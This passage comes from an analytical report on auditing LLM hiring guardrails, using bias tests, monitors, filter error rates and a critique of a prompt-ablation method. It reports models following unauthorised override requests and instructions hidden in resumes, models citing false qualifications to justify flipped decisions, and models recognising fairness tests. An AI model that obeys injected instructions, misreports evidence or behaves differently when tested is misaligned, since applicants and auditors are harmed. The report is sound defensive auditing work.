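| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 93% | 100% |

Scores changed most reliably in response to missing qualifications. Checklists were less dependable than they appear, because the models detected removed qualifications between 26% and 87% of the time.

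Resume order strongly affected comparisons. Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the stronger of two resumes 58% more often when it came second, and in groups of four the strongest resume did best when it was listed last. An order effect isn't discrimination in itself, but it could produce a difference between groups if the software lists applicants alphabetically and some ethnic groups' surnames cluster at one end of the alphabet.

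Caste-associated surnames had no significant overall effect, but individual results could differ sharply. DeepSeek's model scored "Rahul Damor" 30 and "Rahul Tiwari" 70 on the same weakened resume for a surgeon. A further test with 400 first names associated with five racial and ethnic groups in the US found 29 significant differences between groups, all from Nemotron-3-Ultra. An employer that switched models because of price might add or remove a racial gap without knowing it.

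To test permissions, the researchers sent the models requests to override the normal hiring decision on 56 resumes. With only the hiring rule in the prompt, the models complied with unauthorised requests about 65% of the time. Adding explicit rules about what users may change reduced this to 6%, and marking the user's text so that the models could distinguish it from the rules reduced it to about 1%. A system that refused every request would also score well on this test, so the researchers tested authorised requests too. With both the explicit rules and the marking, three of the four models complied with all of them.

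Applicants can also hide requests in their resumes. The best protections reduced compliance with these requests from about 96% to below 6%, but marking the resume text did not stop Nemotron-3-Ultra from following them.

The audit also compared decisions with the reasons the models gave. In 2,191 comparisons, the model was asked for the opposite of its normal decision. It changed its decision in 93, and each time its justification contained a new problem, such as listing a missing qualification as present. This is to be expected, because the resume hadn't changed and couldn't support the opposite decision. In the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same, 8 justifications contained a new problem. If a justification misstates the applicant's qualifications, a log will preserve the false statement, so an auditor should compare the reasons with the resume as well as checking the decision.

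These tests used a fixed set of requests, and determined attackers would adapt. Even a 1% failure rate means 100 successful attacks in 10,000 attempts. Ordinary code that checks a user's role before passing on a request works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions, and Roy and colleagues likewise rely on the software around the model to enforce permissions. They also point out that a permission check doesn't establish whether an authorised request is acceptable. A manager with the right to make exceptions could make them only for men and still pass every check.

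### Monitoring many decisions

A monitor uses logged scores, decisions and group labels to calculate how often each group advances. The other four guardrails don't compare applicants, so only the monitor can detect disparate impact.

In the earlier example, 22 of 106 men and 16 of 106 women reached the cutoff for Diallo's job. The impact ratio was 0.73, but chance could explain the difference. If the next three bookkeeping vacancies have the same results, the totals will be 88 of 424 men and 64 of 424 women. The ratio is still 0.73, but z rises from 1.1 to about 2.1, and the monitor raises an alarm. The output filter could examine all 848 results without finding anything to block.

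Smaller gaps take much longer to detect. If 18% of men and 16% of women advance, z reaches 1.96 only after about 2,700 applicants of each sex. Many name effects in newer models are this small or smaller. In one model that Gao and colleagues tested, the name changed the answer in 547 of 24,024 pairs. A vendor with hundreds of customers could detect such an effect, but a haulage company that hires a few people a year could not.

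Organisations with little data could combine their results. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes how several auditors, each with a small set of test cases, can share aggregated statistics to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. The test cases must represent the people the system serves, or the estimate will be wrong. Auditors also need to combine results separately for each type of job, since pooling across jobs can hide gaps in individual ones.

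A monitor that makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm when no real differences exist. A stricter threshold, such as 1%, reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real differences. A vendor should decide in advance which groups and jobs to compare and how often to check. It should also decide who can suspend the cutoff, because the monitor can record harm but can't stop it.

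Even a good monitor works too late for the first people affected. Diallo and several other women would already have received rejections by the fourth vacancy. A monitor also can't establish why women advance less often, or whether one applicant's name lowered her score. Name-swap tests can detect whether names affect scores before launch, so a vendor needs both the tests and a monitor.

### When the guardrail itself discriminates

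A guardrail can make two kinds of mistake, and each can fall more heavily on one group:

False alarm rate = harmless texts about the group that the guardrail blocks ÷ all harmless texts about the group

Miss rate = harmful texts about the group that the guardrail lets through ÷ all harmful texts about the group

The same definitions apply to texts that members of a group write themselves. The output filter in Diallo's case shows how the rates can differ. If the model had written that Diallo kept the books of a Senegalese women's association, the filter would have withheld this favourable reason because it refers to her sex and origin, but it would have let through the same sentence about a tennis club. It would also have let through a hostile reason such as "may not suit our team" because it contains no forbidden word.

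Suppose a tester has people label 2,000 reasons as harmless or harmful, half of them about applicants from ethnic minorities:

| | Minority applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless reasons | 900 | 900 |
| Wrongly withheld | 90 | 18 |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 2% |
| Harmful reasons | 100 | 100 |
| Wrongly let through | 40 | 20 |
| Miss rate | 40% | 20% |

The filter is right about 92% of the time overall, but for minority applicants it withholds harmless reasons five times as often as for other applicants and misses harmful ones twice as often. Making the filter stricter or looser would reduce one kind of error and increase the other, so the vendor needs a filter that better separates harmful reasons from harmless ones. PolyGuard's results by field don't reveal such differences between groups, so a vendor has to measure them itself.

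Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that missing harmful messages and flagging harmless ones often have the same cause, which is that filters judge a message's words instead of what it does. They cite earlier research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. They also tested five open systems in eleven languages on harmful and harmless texts with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated the two less well than native speakers did. One system made both kinds of error most often in the same language. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety technology, but they used public test sets.

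The results also show why testers should report both rates. A filter that can't process a language may flag almost nothing in it. Its false alarm rate will then be close to zero, so the filter will seem to treat speakers of that language well even though it offers them almost no protection.

Similar problems occur within English. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators on five dialects and found them more restrictive and less protective for dialect speakers, although Indian English showed almost no gap. Training on a balanced mix of dialects removed much of the difference. A tool for drafting police reports could have the same fault if it filters offensive language. It might delete more of what a speaker of African American English said, and those words could matter to his defence.

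A guardrail's scores can depend on the language of its policy as well as the language of the text it checks. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes work at Mozilla.ai on advice for refugees and asylum seekers. Native speakers evaluated 120 pairs of scenarios across English, Farsi, Arabic, Kurdish and Pashto, and the team turned recurring failures into written policies for guardrails. The guardrails often scored responses differently when given the same policy in English and in Farsi. They also approved factual claims that they had no way to check. Pakzad doesn't report how large the score differences were, and the work didn't involve hiring.

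When 35 conference participants compared guardrails with and without tools such as web search, 90% of the verdicts agreed. In one case, a search exposed a factual error that the guardrail without tools had missed. Search can help a guardrail check whether a charity exists, but it can't correct a guardrail that applies a different standard to Farsi speakers. An employer that recruits in several languages should therefore test the guardrail with matched harmless and harmful examples in each language, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the policy's wording or the model that applies it.

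## Testing which guardrails help: a method tried on resumes and reoffending

Vendors usually put several guardrails in one prompt, and an instruction that helps on its own may do nothing or cause harm when combined with others. Comparing the full prompt with one that has no guardrails can't show which instructions made the difference. In *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?*, Das Antar, Huan and Banovic (2025) proposed a method for measuring each guardrail's contribution and tried it on judging resumes and predicting reoffending. They suggest it could "support auditability, traceability, and non-discrimination in high-risk applications", provided policymakers contribute to the data.

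### How the method works

The method tests guardrails written as instructions in the prompt. It requires a set of files with known answers, such as resumes that experts have labelled high or low quality. Engineers write N candidate instructions. Each can be included or left out, which gives 2ᴺ possible prompts, or 128 for seven instructions.

The method gives each guardrail a probability θ (theta) of being switched on, with the goal of finding the values of θ that bring the model's answers closest to the experts' labels. It uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior (how plausible each value is before anyone looks at the data) and updates it with the data to get a posterior. The prior is a bell curve centred on 0.5 and cut off at 0 and 1, so every guardrail starts out as likely to be useful as not.

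To measure how close the answers are, Das Antar and colleagues use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two distributions. With two possible labels, the formula is:

KL = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here p is the share of resumes the experts labelled high quality, q is the share the model labelled high quality, and ln is the natural logarithm. KL is 0 when the shares are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. If the experts labelled 50% of resumes high quality, KL is about 0.020 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) when the model labelled 60% high quality, and about 0.087 nats when it labelled 70%.

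The method treats 1/KL as proportional to the likelihood, the number that says how well a setting fits the data. The prompt that produced 60% therefore counts about four times as heavily as the one that produced 70%. A program then explores possible values of θ by repeating four steps:

1. Propose a new θ for each guardrail, close to the current one.
2. Toss a coin weighted by θ for each guardrail to decide which instructions go into the prompt.
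3. Get the model's answers for all the files and calculate KL.
4. Move to the new values if they fit better, taking the prior into account. If they fit worse, move only some of the time, and less often the worse they fit.

The program discards the first 2,500 rounds and keeps the next 10,000. Values of θ that fit well appear often among the kept values, which together approximate the posterior.

An engineer can use the result in three ways. Under the mean cutoff, the program switches on a guardrail for everyone if its average θ is above 0.5. Under the sample cutoff, it draws a fresh set of θ values for each file and switches on the guardrails whose values exceed 0.5. Under the coin-toss rule, it also draws fresh values for each file, but then tosses a weighted coin for each guardrail. Only the mean cutoff gives every applicant the same prompt.

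### Replacing 623,360 queries

Testing all 4,870 resumes in the experiment under each of the 128 prompts would have taken 623,360 queries to GPT-4o. Das Antar and colleagues instead trained a surrogate, a small neural network that predicts GPT-4o's answer on this one task from a resume's main features and the list of active guardrails. To train it, they queried GPT-4o on 800 resumes under each prompt, or 102,400 queries in all.

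They measured its success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If the task is to find high-quality resumes, precision is the share of resumes labelled high that really are high, and recall is the share of high-quality resumes that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The surrogate's F1 was 0.91 on answers held out of training. For reoffending, the researchers used 153,600 queries instead of 935,680, and the surrogate's F1 was 0.934. They used the surrogates to estimate θ, then used GPT-4o for the final results. A vendor with two or three guardrails has only four or eight prompts to compare, so it could skip the surrogate.

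### The results for resumes

Three of the seven resume guardrails described what makes a good resume, and three gave instructions to counter bias. The last was deliberately wrong, to check whether the method would reject it. The intervals in the table contain the most credible 94% of values for θ.

| Instruction | Average θ | 94% interval | On in 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Consider experience, career profile, gaps and skills | 0.37 | 0 to 0.78 | 36.5% |
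| 2. Look for extras such as volunteering, honours or military experience | 0.36 | 0 to 0.76 | 34.7% |
| 3. Better applicants have more experience, fewer gaps, and more certificates, languages or honours | 0.64 | 0.25 to 1 | 65.2% |
| 4. Ignore the name | 0.41 | 0 to 0.83 | 43.2% |
| 5. Don't infer or consider gender | 0.42 | 0 to 0.85 | 41.6% |
| 6. Don't infer or consider ethnicity | 0.52 | 0.09 to 0.99 | 51.5% |
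| 7. The opposite of instruction 3 | 0.35 | 0 to 0.75 | 32.7% |

The mean cutoff keeps instructions 3 and 6, although instruction 6 averages 0.52, barely above the 0.50 expected by chance. Das Antar and colleagues present this result as successfully combining evidence about good resumes with protection against bias. When they tested the three counter-bias instructions without the others, the averages were 0.50 to 0.52. They think GPT-4o's training may already have dealt with these biases.

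The method's most useful result shows how the instructions interact, which testing each one alone would have missed. Instructions 1 and 2 both averaged above 0.5 when tested as a pair. Adding instruction 3 lowered their averages to 0.38 and 0.36, probably because it largely overlaps with them.

### The results for reoffending

The second experiment used the Broward County records behind the COMPAS dispute. The researchers removed incomplete records, leaving 6,172, then repeated some to balance reoffending across sexes and ethnic groups, for a total of 7,310. GPT-4o had to predict whether each defendant had reoffended within two years.

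The method kept three instructions to consider well-known risk factors, the extent of past criminal involvement, and a history of violence. It rejected another about criminal personality, which the researchers attribute to overlap with the others. It also rejected the three instructions to ignore the defendant's name, sex and race, each with an average θ of 0.36.

| F1 score | Resumes | Reoffending |
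|---|---|---|
| No guardrails | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Best fixed set of guardrails | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Mean cutoff | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Sample cutoff | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Coin toss | 0.71 | 0.66 |

### How much the scores prove

None of these F1 scores comes from held-out data. Das Antar and colleagues used the same files to estimate θ, find the best fixed set and calculate the final scores. Only the surrogates had a separate test set. Reusing the files probably exaggerates the gains only slightly, because there are seven values of θ and thousands of files, but the gains are small and the paper gives no intervals for them.

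Half of the resumes are labeled "high", so a model that rated every resume high would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. That is better than GPT-4o without guardrails and almost as good as the best fixed set. If half of the defendants in the balanced data reoffended, predicting that everyone would reoffend would also score 0.67, higher than every result in the reoffending column. The F1 scores are therefore hard to interpret without the underlying precision and recall.

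The 0.71 is also puzzling. The researchers call the best fixed set an upper bound on performance, and they attribute the higher score to their method choosing guardrails separately for each resume. But the coin tosses don't depend on the resume's contents. Over many resumes, random switching mixes the results of the fixed prompts, and the F1 of the mixture can't exceed that of the best fixed prompt. The extra 0.03 must have another source, perhaps variation between GPT-4o's runs or the random order in which the researchers listed the guardrails.

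The resume labels raise a more basic problem. They come from *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003), the original name-swap experiment on American employers. Das Antar and colleagues say professional evaluators assigned the labels. But Bertrand and Mullainathan report that they sorted the resumes themselves, using criteria such as experience, employment gaps and skills, and they call the result "admittedly subjective". To widen the difference, they then added honours, certificates, languages and similar features to the better resumes.

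Instructions 1 to 3 repeat this procedure almost word for word, so the winning guardrail gave GPT-4o the researchers' steps for making the answer key. This is a fair test of whether the method can find a relevant instruction, but it doesn't show that the instruction helps an employer find good workers.

Instruction 3 could also do harm. It describes better applicants as having "fewer holes in their employment history", so a vendor that adopted it would be instructing its ranker to penalise Amina Diallo for her 14-month gap. The method would count this as an improvement even if more women than men had such gaps and the job didn't require recent experience.

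### Why the intervals are so wide

The interval for the best resume instruction runs from 0.25 to 1, and the interval for its deliberately wrong opposite runs from 0 to 0.75. The two overlap across half of the possible range, and using more resumes would not have narrowed them.

The cause is the coin toss in step 2. The program judges each proposed θ by a single toss per guardrail and applies the result to all 4,870 resumes. One toss reveals little about a coin. If it lands heads, we can rule out a coin that always lands tails, but a fair coin and a heavily weighted one both remain plausible.

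This puts a ceiling on the average θ. Suppose that prompts with a certain guardrail fit the labels perfectly and prompts without it don't fit at all. The posterior is then the prior multiplied by θ. The prior has an average of 0.5 and a variance of about 0.073, so the average θ in the posterior is:

(0.073 + 0.5²) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.65

The 94% interval would run from about 0.25 to 1. For a guardrail that always ruined the fit, the average would be 0.35 and the interval about 0 to 0.75. Instructions 3 and 7 had almost exactly these results, so the method distinguished them about as sharply as it could. But the intervals mostly reflect the design of the coin toss, so an engineer can't use them to tell how certain it is that a guardrail helps.

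The likelihood is also a problem because 1/KL has no upper limit. If half of the labels are "high", a prompt that leads the model to label 50.5% of resumes "high" gets about 100 times the weight of one that leads to 55%. A guardrail can therefore rank first because its total happened to land very close to half. And since KL compares only totals, it would be 0 even if the model got every resume wrong. Comparing the model's answer with the label for each resume would fix both problems, and each extra resume would then add evidence.

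### Rejecting the instruction to ignore race

In the reoffending task, the method dropped the instructions to ignore name, sex and race because predictions matched past outcomes less closely when they were included. Das Antar and colleagues suggest that these instructions removed useful context. They argue that decision-makers in criminal justice may legitimately consider demographic information, whereas in hiring such information is more likely to introduce bias. Elsewhere, they justify the same instructions by saying that demographic factors don't directly predict reoffending.

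The experiment provides little evidence that race is useful context. Since KL compares totals, the low θ means only that the overall share of defendants predicted to reoffend moved away from the share in the data. The individual predictions could have become better or worse. The researchers had also balanced reoffending across groups, so race alone couldn't have predicted it. Race might still have helped when combined with other information, for example if the same number of past convictions predicted different risks in different groups, but the paper doesn't test this.

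The legal objection would remain even if race did improve the predictions. Zollo and colleagues say people often take the ban on disparate treatment to mean that protected characteristics shouldn't be direct inputs to a decision. A better fit to past outcomes doesn't lift that ban, particularly when the outcomes depend on whom the police arrested. In Wisconsin, the objection is weaker for sex, because the *Loomis* court accepted its use in COMPAS for the sake of accuracy. A US court would apply its strictest constitutional test to the use of race.

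An agency that followed the method could also create evidence against itself. Its records would show that it tested an instruction to ignore race and then removed it to match the data more closely. The agency would do better to take race and sex out of the file before the model reads it, and to keep any protective instruction the law requires. It could then use the method to choose among the remaining instructions.

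### What the method adds to the three duties

The method makes a system somewhat more auditable. It breaks a long prompt into separate instructions and produces a number for each. Including the wrong instruction checks whether the test can detect a mistake. An outsider with the labelled files, the instructions and access to the same model could repeat the work. Few vendors could currently produce anything comparable for their own prompts.

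The method does less for traceability. The researchers evaluated guardrails across whole datasets, not individual decisions, so the results don't show why Diallo scored 64. The coin-toss rule, which had the highest F1, would make individual scores harder to explain. In the resume experiment, instruction 3 was on for about 65% of draws, so if two applicants had identical resumes, the model would get that instruction for only one of them about 45% of the time. If the seven switches were independent, the model would get the same prompt for both applicants only about 1% of the time.

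In the reoffending task, the instruction to ignore race was on in 34.7% of draws, so a court that used the coin-toss rule would tell the model to ignore race for only about a third of defendants. Random switching doesn't favour any group on average, but a defendant could still get a high risk rating because of the toss. The AI Act also requires testing to ensure that high-risk systems perform consistently for their purpose, which is hard to claim for a system whose instructions change at random from person to person.

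A vendor that used random switching anyway would have to log which guardrails were on for each applicant and their order, because the researchers found that order can affect the output. Recording only a template number, such as "template 14", would no longer be enough. The mean cutoff avoids this extra logging, and it scored as well as the best fixed set on both tasks.

### A perfect score with an impact ratio of 0.25

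The method's weakest point is non-discrimination, because the likelihood doesn't take groups into account. Suppose 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B apply, and experts consider 50 in each group qualified. The model selects 80 from A and 20 from B:

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, according to experts | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Selected by the model | 80% | 20% | 50% |
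| KL | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |

The model selects half of all applicants, as the experts would, so the overall KL is 0 and the fit appears perfect. But the impact ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25, far below the four-fifths threshold. Das Antar and colleagues chose F1 over fairness measures because their datasets were demographically balanced, but this example shows that a model's decisions can be unbalanced even when the labels are perfectly balanced.

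The repair is to calculate KL within each group and then average the results. For group A:

KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22 nats

Group B gives the same figure, so the average is 0.22 instead of 0. If a different set of guardrails led the model to select 55 from A and 45 from B, the average would be about 0.005. The second set's likelihood would then be about 44 times the first's, whereas the original version gives both sets the same likelihood.

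This version still reflects any bias in the experts' labels. If the experts had wrongly judged 60 people qualified in group A and only 30 in group B, a model that selected 60 and 30 would have a KL of 0 and an impact ratio of 0.5. This version also doesn't detect whether the model picked the right 50 people in each group, so a tester should also compare how often the model rejects qualified applicants from each group. Both calculations require group labels, and using ethnicity labels in the EU requires meeting the conditions of Article 4a of the AI Act.

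The resume summaries that Zollo and colleagues tested had the same problem. Their quality scores differed by at most 0.02 between groups, but with the highest-scoring model's summaries, the simulated interview rate was about 5 percentage points higher for White candidates than for Black or Hispanic candidates. A single score such as F1 or overall KL can miss gaps like this, so it can't replace a count of who gets selected.

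### A test plan for Diallo's vendor

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined in advance. One purpose of the tests is to identify the most suitable measures for managing risk, including guardrails. The Act sets no numbers, but the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires providers to explain why their metrics are appropriate.

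Diallo's vendor might start with its existing counter-bias instruction and output filter, and add a new instruction to count total experience and ignore employment gaps. It would first fix the model version, the wording and order of the instructions, the settings, the employer's weights and the cutoff of 70. The prompt should include the employer's real company description, since Karvonen and Marks found disparities that appeared only with such details.

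The vendor then needs labelled resumes. People who know bookkeeping should judge them without seeing names or the prompt, so that the labels aren't a copy of the guardrails. The vendor can use some of the resumes to develop its instructions, but must keep the rest unseen until the final test.

Before that test, it writes down what counts as a pass. A common mistake is to pass a system because the test found no statistically significant gap, when the test may just have been too small to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) show a better approach in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They fixed their main test beforehand and sent five current models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons.

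They then checked how large a gap they could have missed. For rankings of job applicants, a larger follow-up put any penalty for Black candidates below 0.052 rank positions, within the margin of 0.067 they had set. For lending and triage, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions respectively, so they don't claim to have ruled out a penalty of 0.067 there. They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to test the analysis. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero.

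Suppose Diallo's vendor sets its margin at 3 percentage points. Its unseen set has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the experts judged the same share of each suitable. The output filter can't change a score, so the vendor tests it separately for false alarms and misses. The two instructions make four prompts, with these invented results:

| Prompt | Men at 70 or above | Women at 70 or above | Impact ratio | Gap, with 95% interval |
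|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither instruction | 21.0% | 16.0% | 0.76 | 5.0 points (1.6 to 8.4) |
| Counter-bias only | 20.8% | 16.2% | 0.78 | 4.6 points (1.2 to 8.0) |
| Total experience only | 20.0% | 19.2% | 0.96 | 0.8 points (−2.7 to 4.3) |
| Both | 19.9% | 19.3% | 0.97 | 0.6 points (−2.9 to 4.1) |

The counter-bias instruction makes almost no difference, and the instruction about experience removes most of the gap. But the prompt with both instructions still fails the vendor's standard, because its interval extends to 4.1 points and the margin is 3. If the gap stayed at 0.6 points, the vendor would need about 2,100 resumes of each sex to bring the whole interval within the margin. The vendor should collect that many or report that the test was inconclusive, but not raise the margin to 5 points after seeing the result. In the US, it should also record its job-related reason for the new instruction.

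The vendor should make the same comparison for ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and ethnicity, and report how many suitable applicants the ranker missed in each group. It should also test its security guardrails in the same configuration. Roy and colleagues point out that controls meant to block unauthorised requests may also change how a model reads legitimate evidence.

### Name swaps that the model doesn't recognise

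Name swaps belong in the plan because group results can look even while individual applicants are affected by their names. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) applied two measures to 18 models that graded call-centre workers from 3,000 real transcripts. Adapted to Diallo's ranker, they are:

Flip rate = pairs in which the swap changes the decision ÷ all pairs

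Mean absolute score difference = average size of the change in score, ignoring its direction

Both measures are above zero for any system whose output varies from run to run, so the vendor needs a baseline from rerunning resumes with the name unchanged. If the decision flips in 2% of those reruns but 5% of name swaps, the name probably affects the decision. Neither measure shows which group benefits, so the vendor should also report the average difference and its direction.

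Models may detect such tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names side by side, the models ranked all four equal every time. When the models were asked afterwards what the request was for, their answers described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, without prompting. But the models also tied every set in which only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties may reflect identical qualifications. Either way, a side-by-side test of identical resumes reveals no preference, so the vendor should submit swapped resumes one at a time or mix them with others of varying quality.

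Mixing also creates a risk that the groups being compared will receive different applications. This happened in one part of the same study, where rewording the instructions seemed to reverse the result for Black candidates, with a raw difference of −0.32 rating points. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the effect of wording almost vanished. The vendor therefore has to check that every name appears equally often with strong and weak resumes, including in any subset it analyses separately.

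### Retesting and keeping the evidence

Roy and colleagues warn that changing the model, prompt, answer format, screening rules or permissions can alter the behaviour that an earlier approval was based on. The vendor should therefore list in advance which changes trigger a full test, including a new model, a new instruction or a change to an employer's cutoff. If the vendor tests on the same unseen resumes every time, it will gradually learn to write prompts that suit them, so it needs to replace some of them for each round.

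Besides the signed test reports that Annex IV requires, the vendor should keep the test resumes, raw outputs, code and written pass marks for every test, including those it failed. An auditor who had only a summary table could not check the numbers.

| Part of the plan | Duty it supports | Main legal source |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen configuration | Traceability: link a live score to the system that was tested | AI Act, Article 12 and Annex IV |
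| Pass marks fixed beforehand | Test against metrics and thresholds set in advance | AI Act, Article 9 |
| Each guardrail on and off | Choose suitable risk measures; look for less discriminatory alternatives | AI Act, Article 9; Title VII; EU equality directives |
| Results by group, with intervals | Report accuracy for particular groups; detect disparate impact | AI Act, Annex IV; Title VII; EU equality directives |
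| Name swaps | Detect disparate treatment | Title VII; EU equality directives |
| Retesting after changes | Manage risk throughout the system's life | AI Act, Articles 9 and 72 |
| Signed reports, raw outputs and code | Auditability: let others check the results | AI Act, Annex IV and Article 74 |

### Duties that no guardrail test can meet

Companies owe some duties to individuals, and tests can't fulfil them. These include telling Diallo that software assessed her, giving her a copy of her data and explaining her rejection. They also include logging her score and the recruiter's click, and giving a trained person enough time to review her resume. The vendor could pass every test in the table while the haulage company did none of these things.

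A vendor-designed test can't make an audit independent. It also can't replace monitoring after launch, because real applicants may differ from the test set and each employer sets its own cutoff.

Comparing prompts cannot show that a hiring criterion is justified, because the experts' labels record their opinions of what makes a good bookkeeper rather than which people do the job well.
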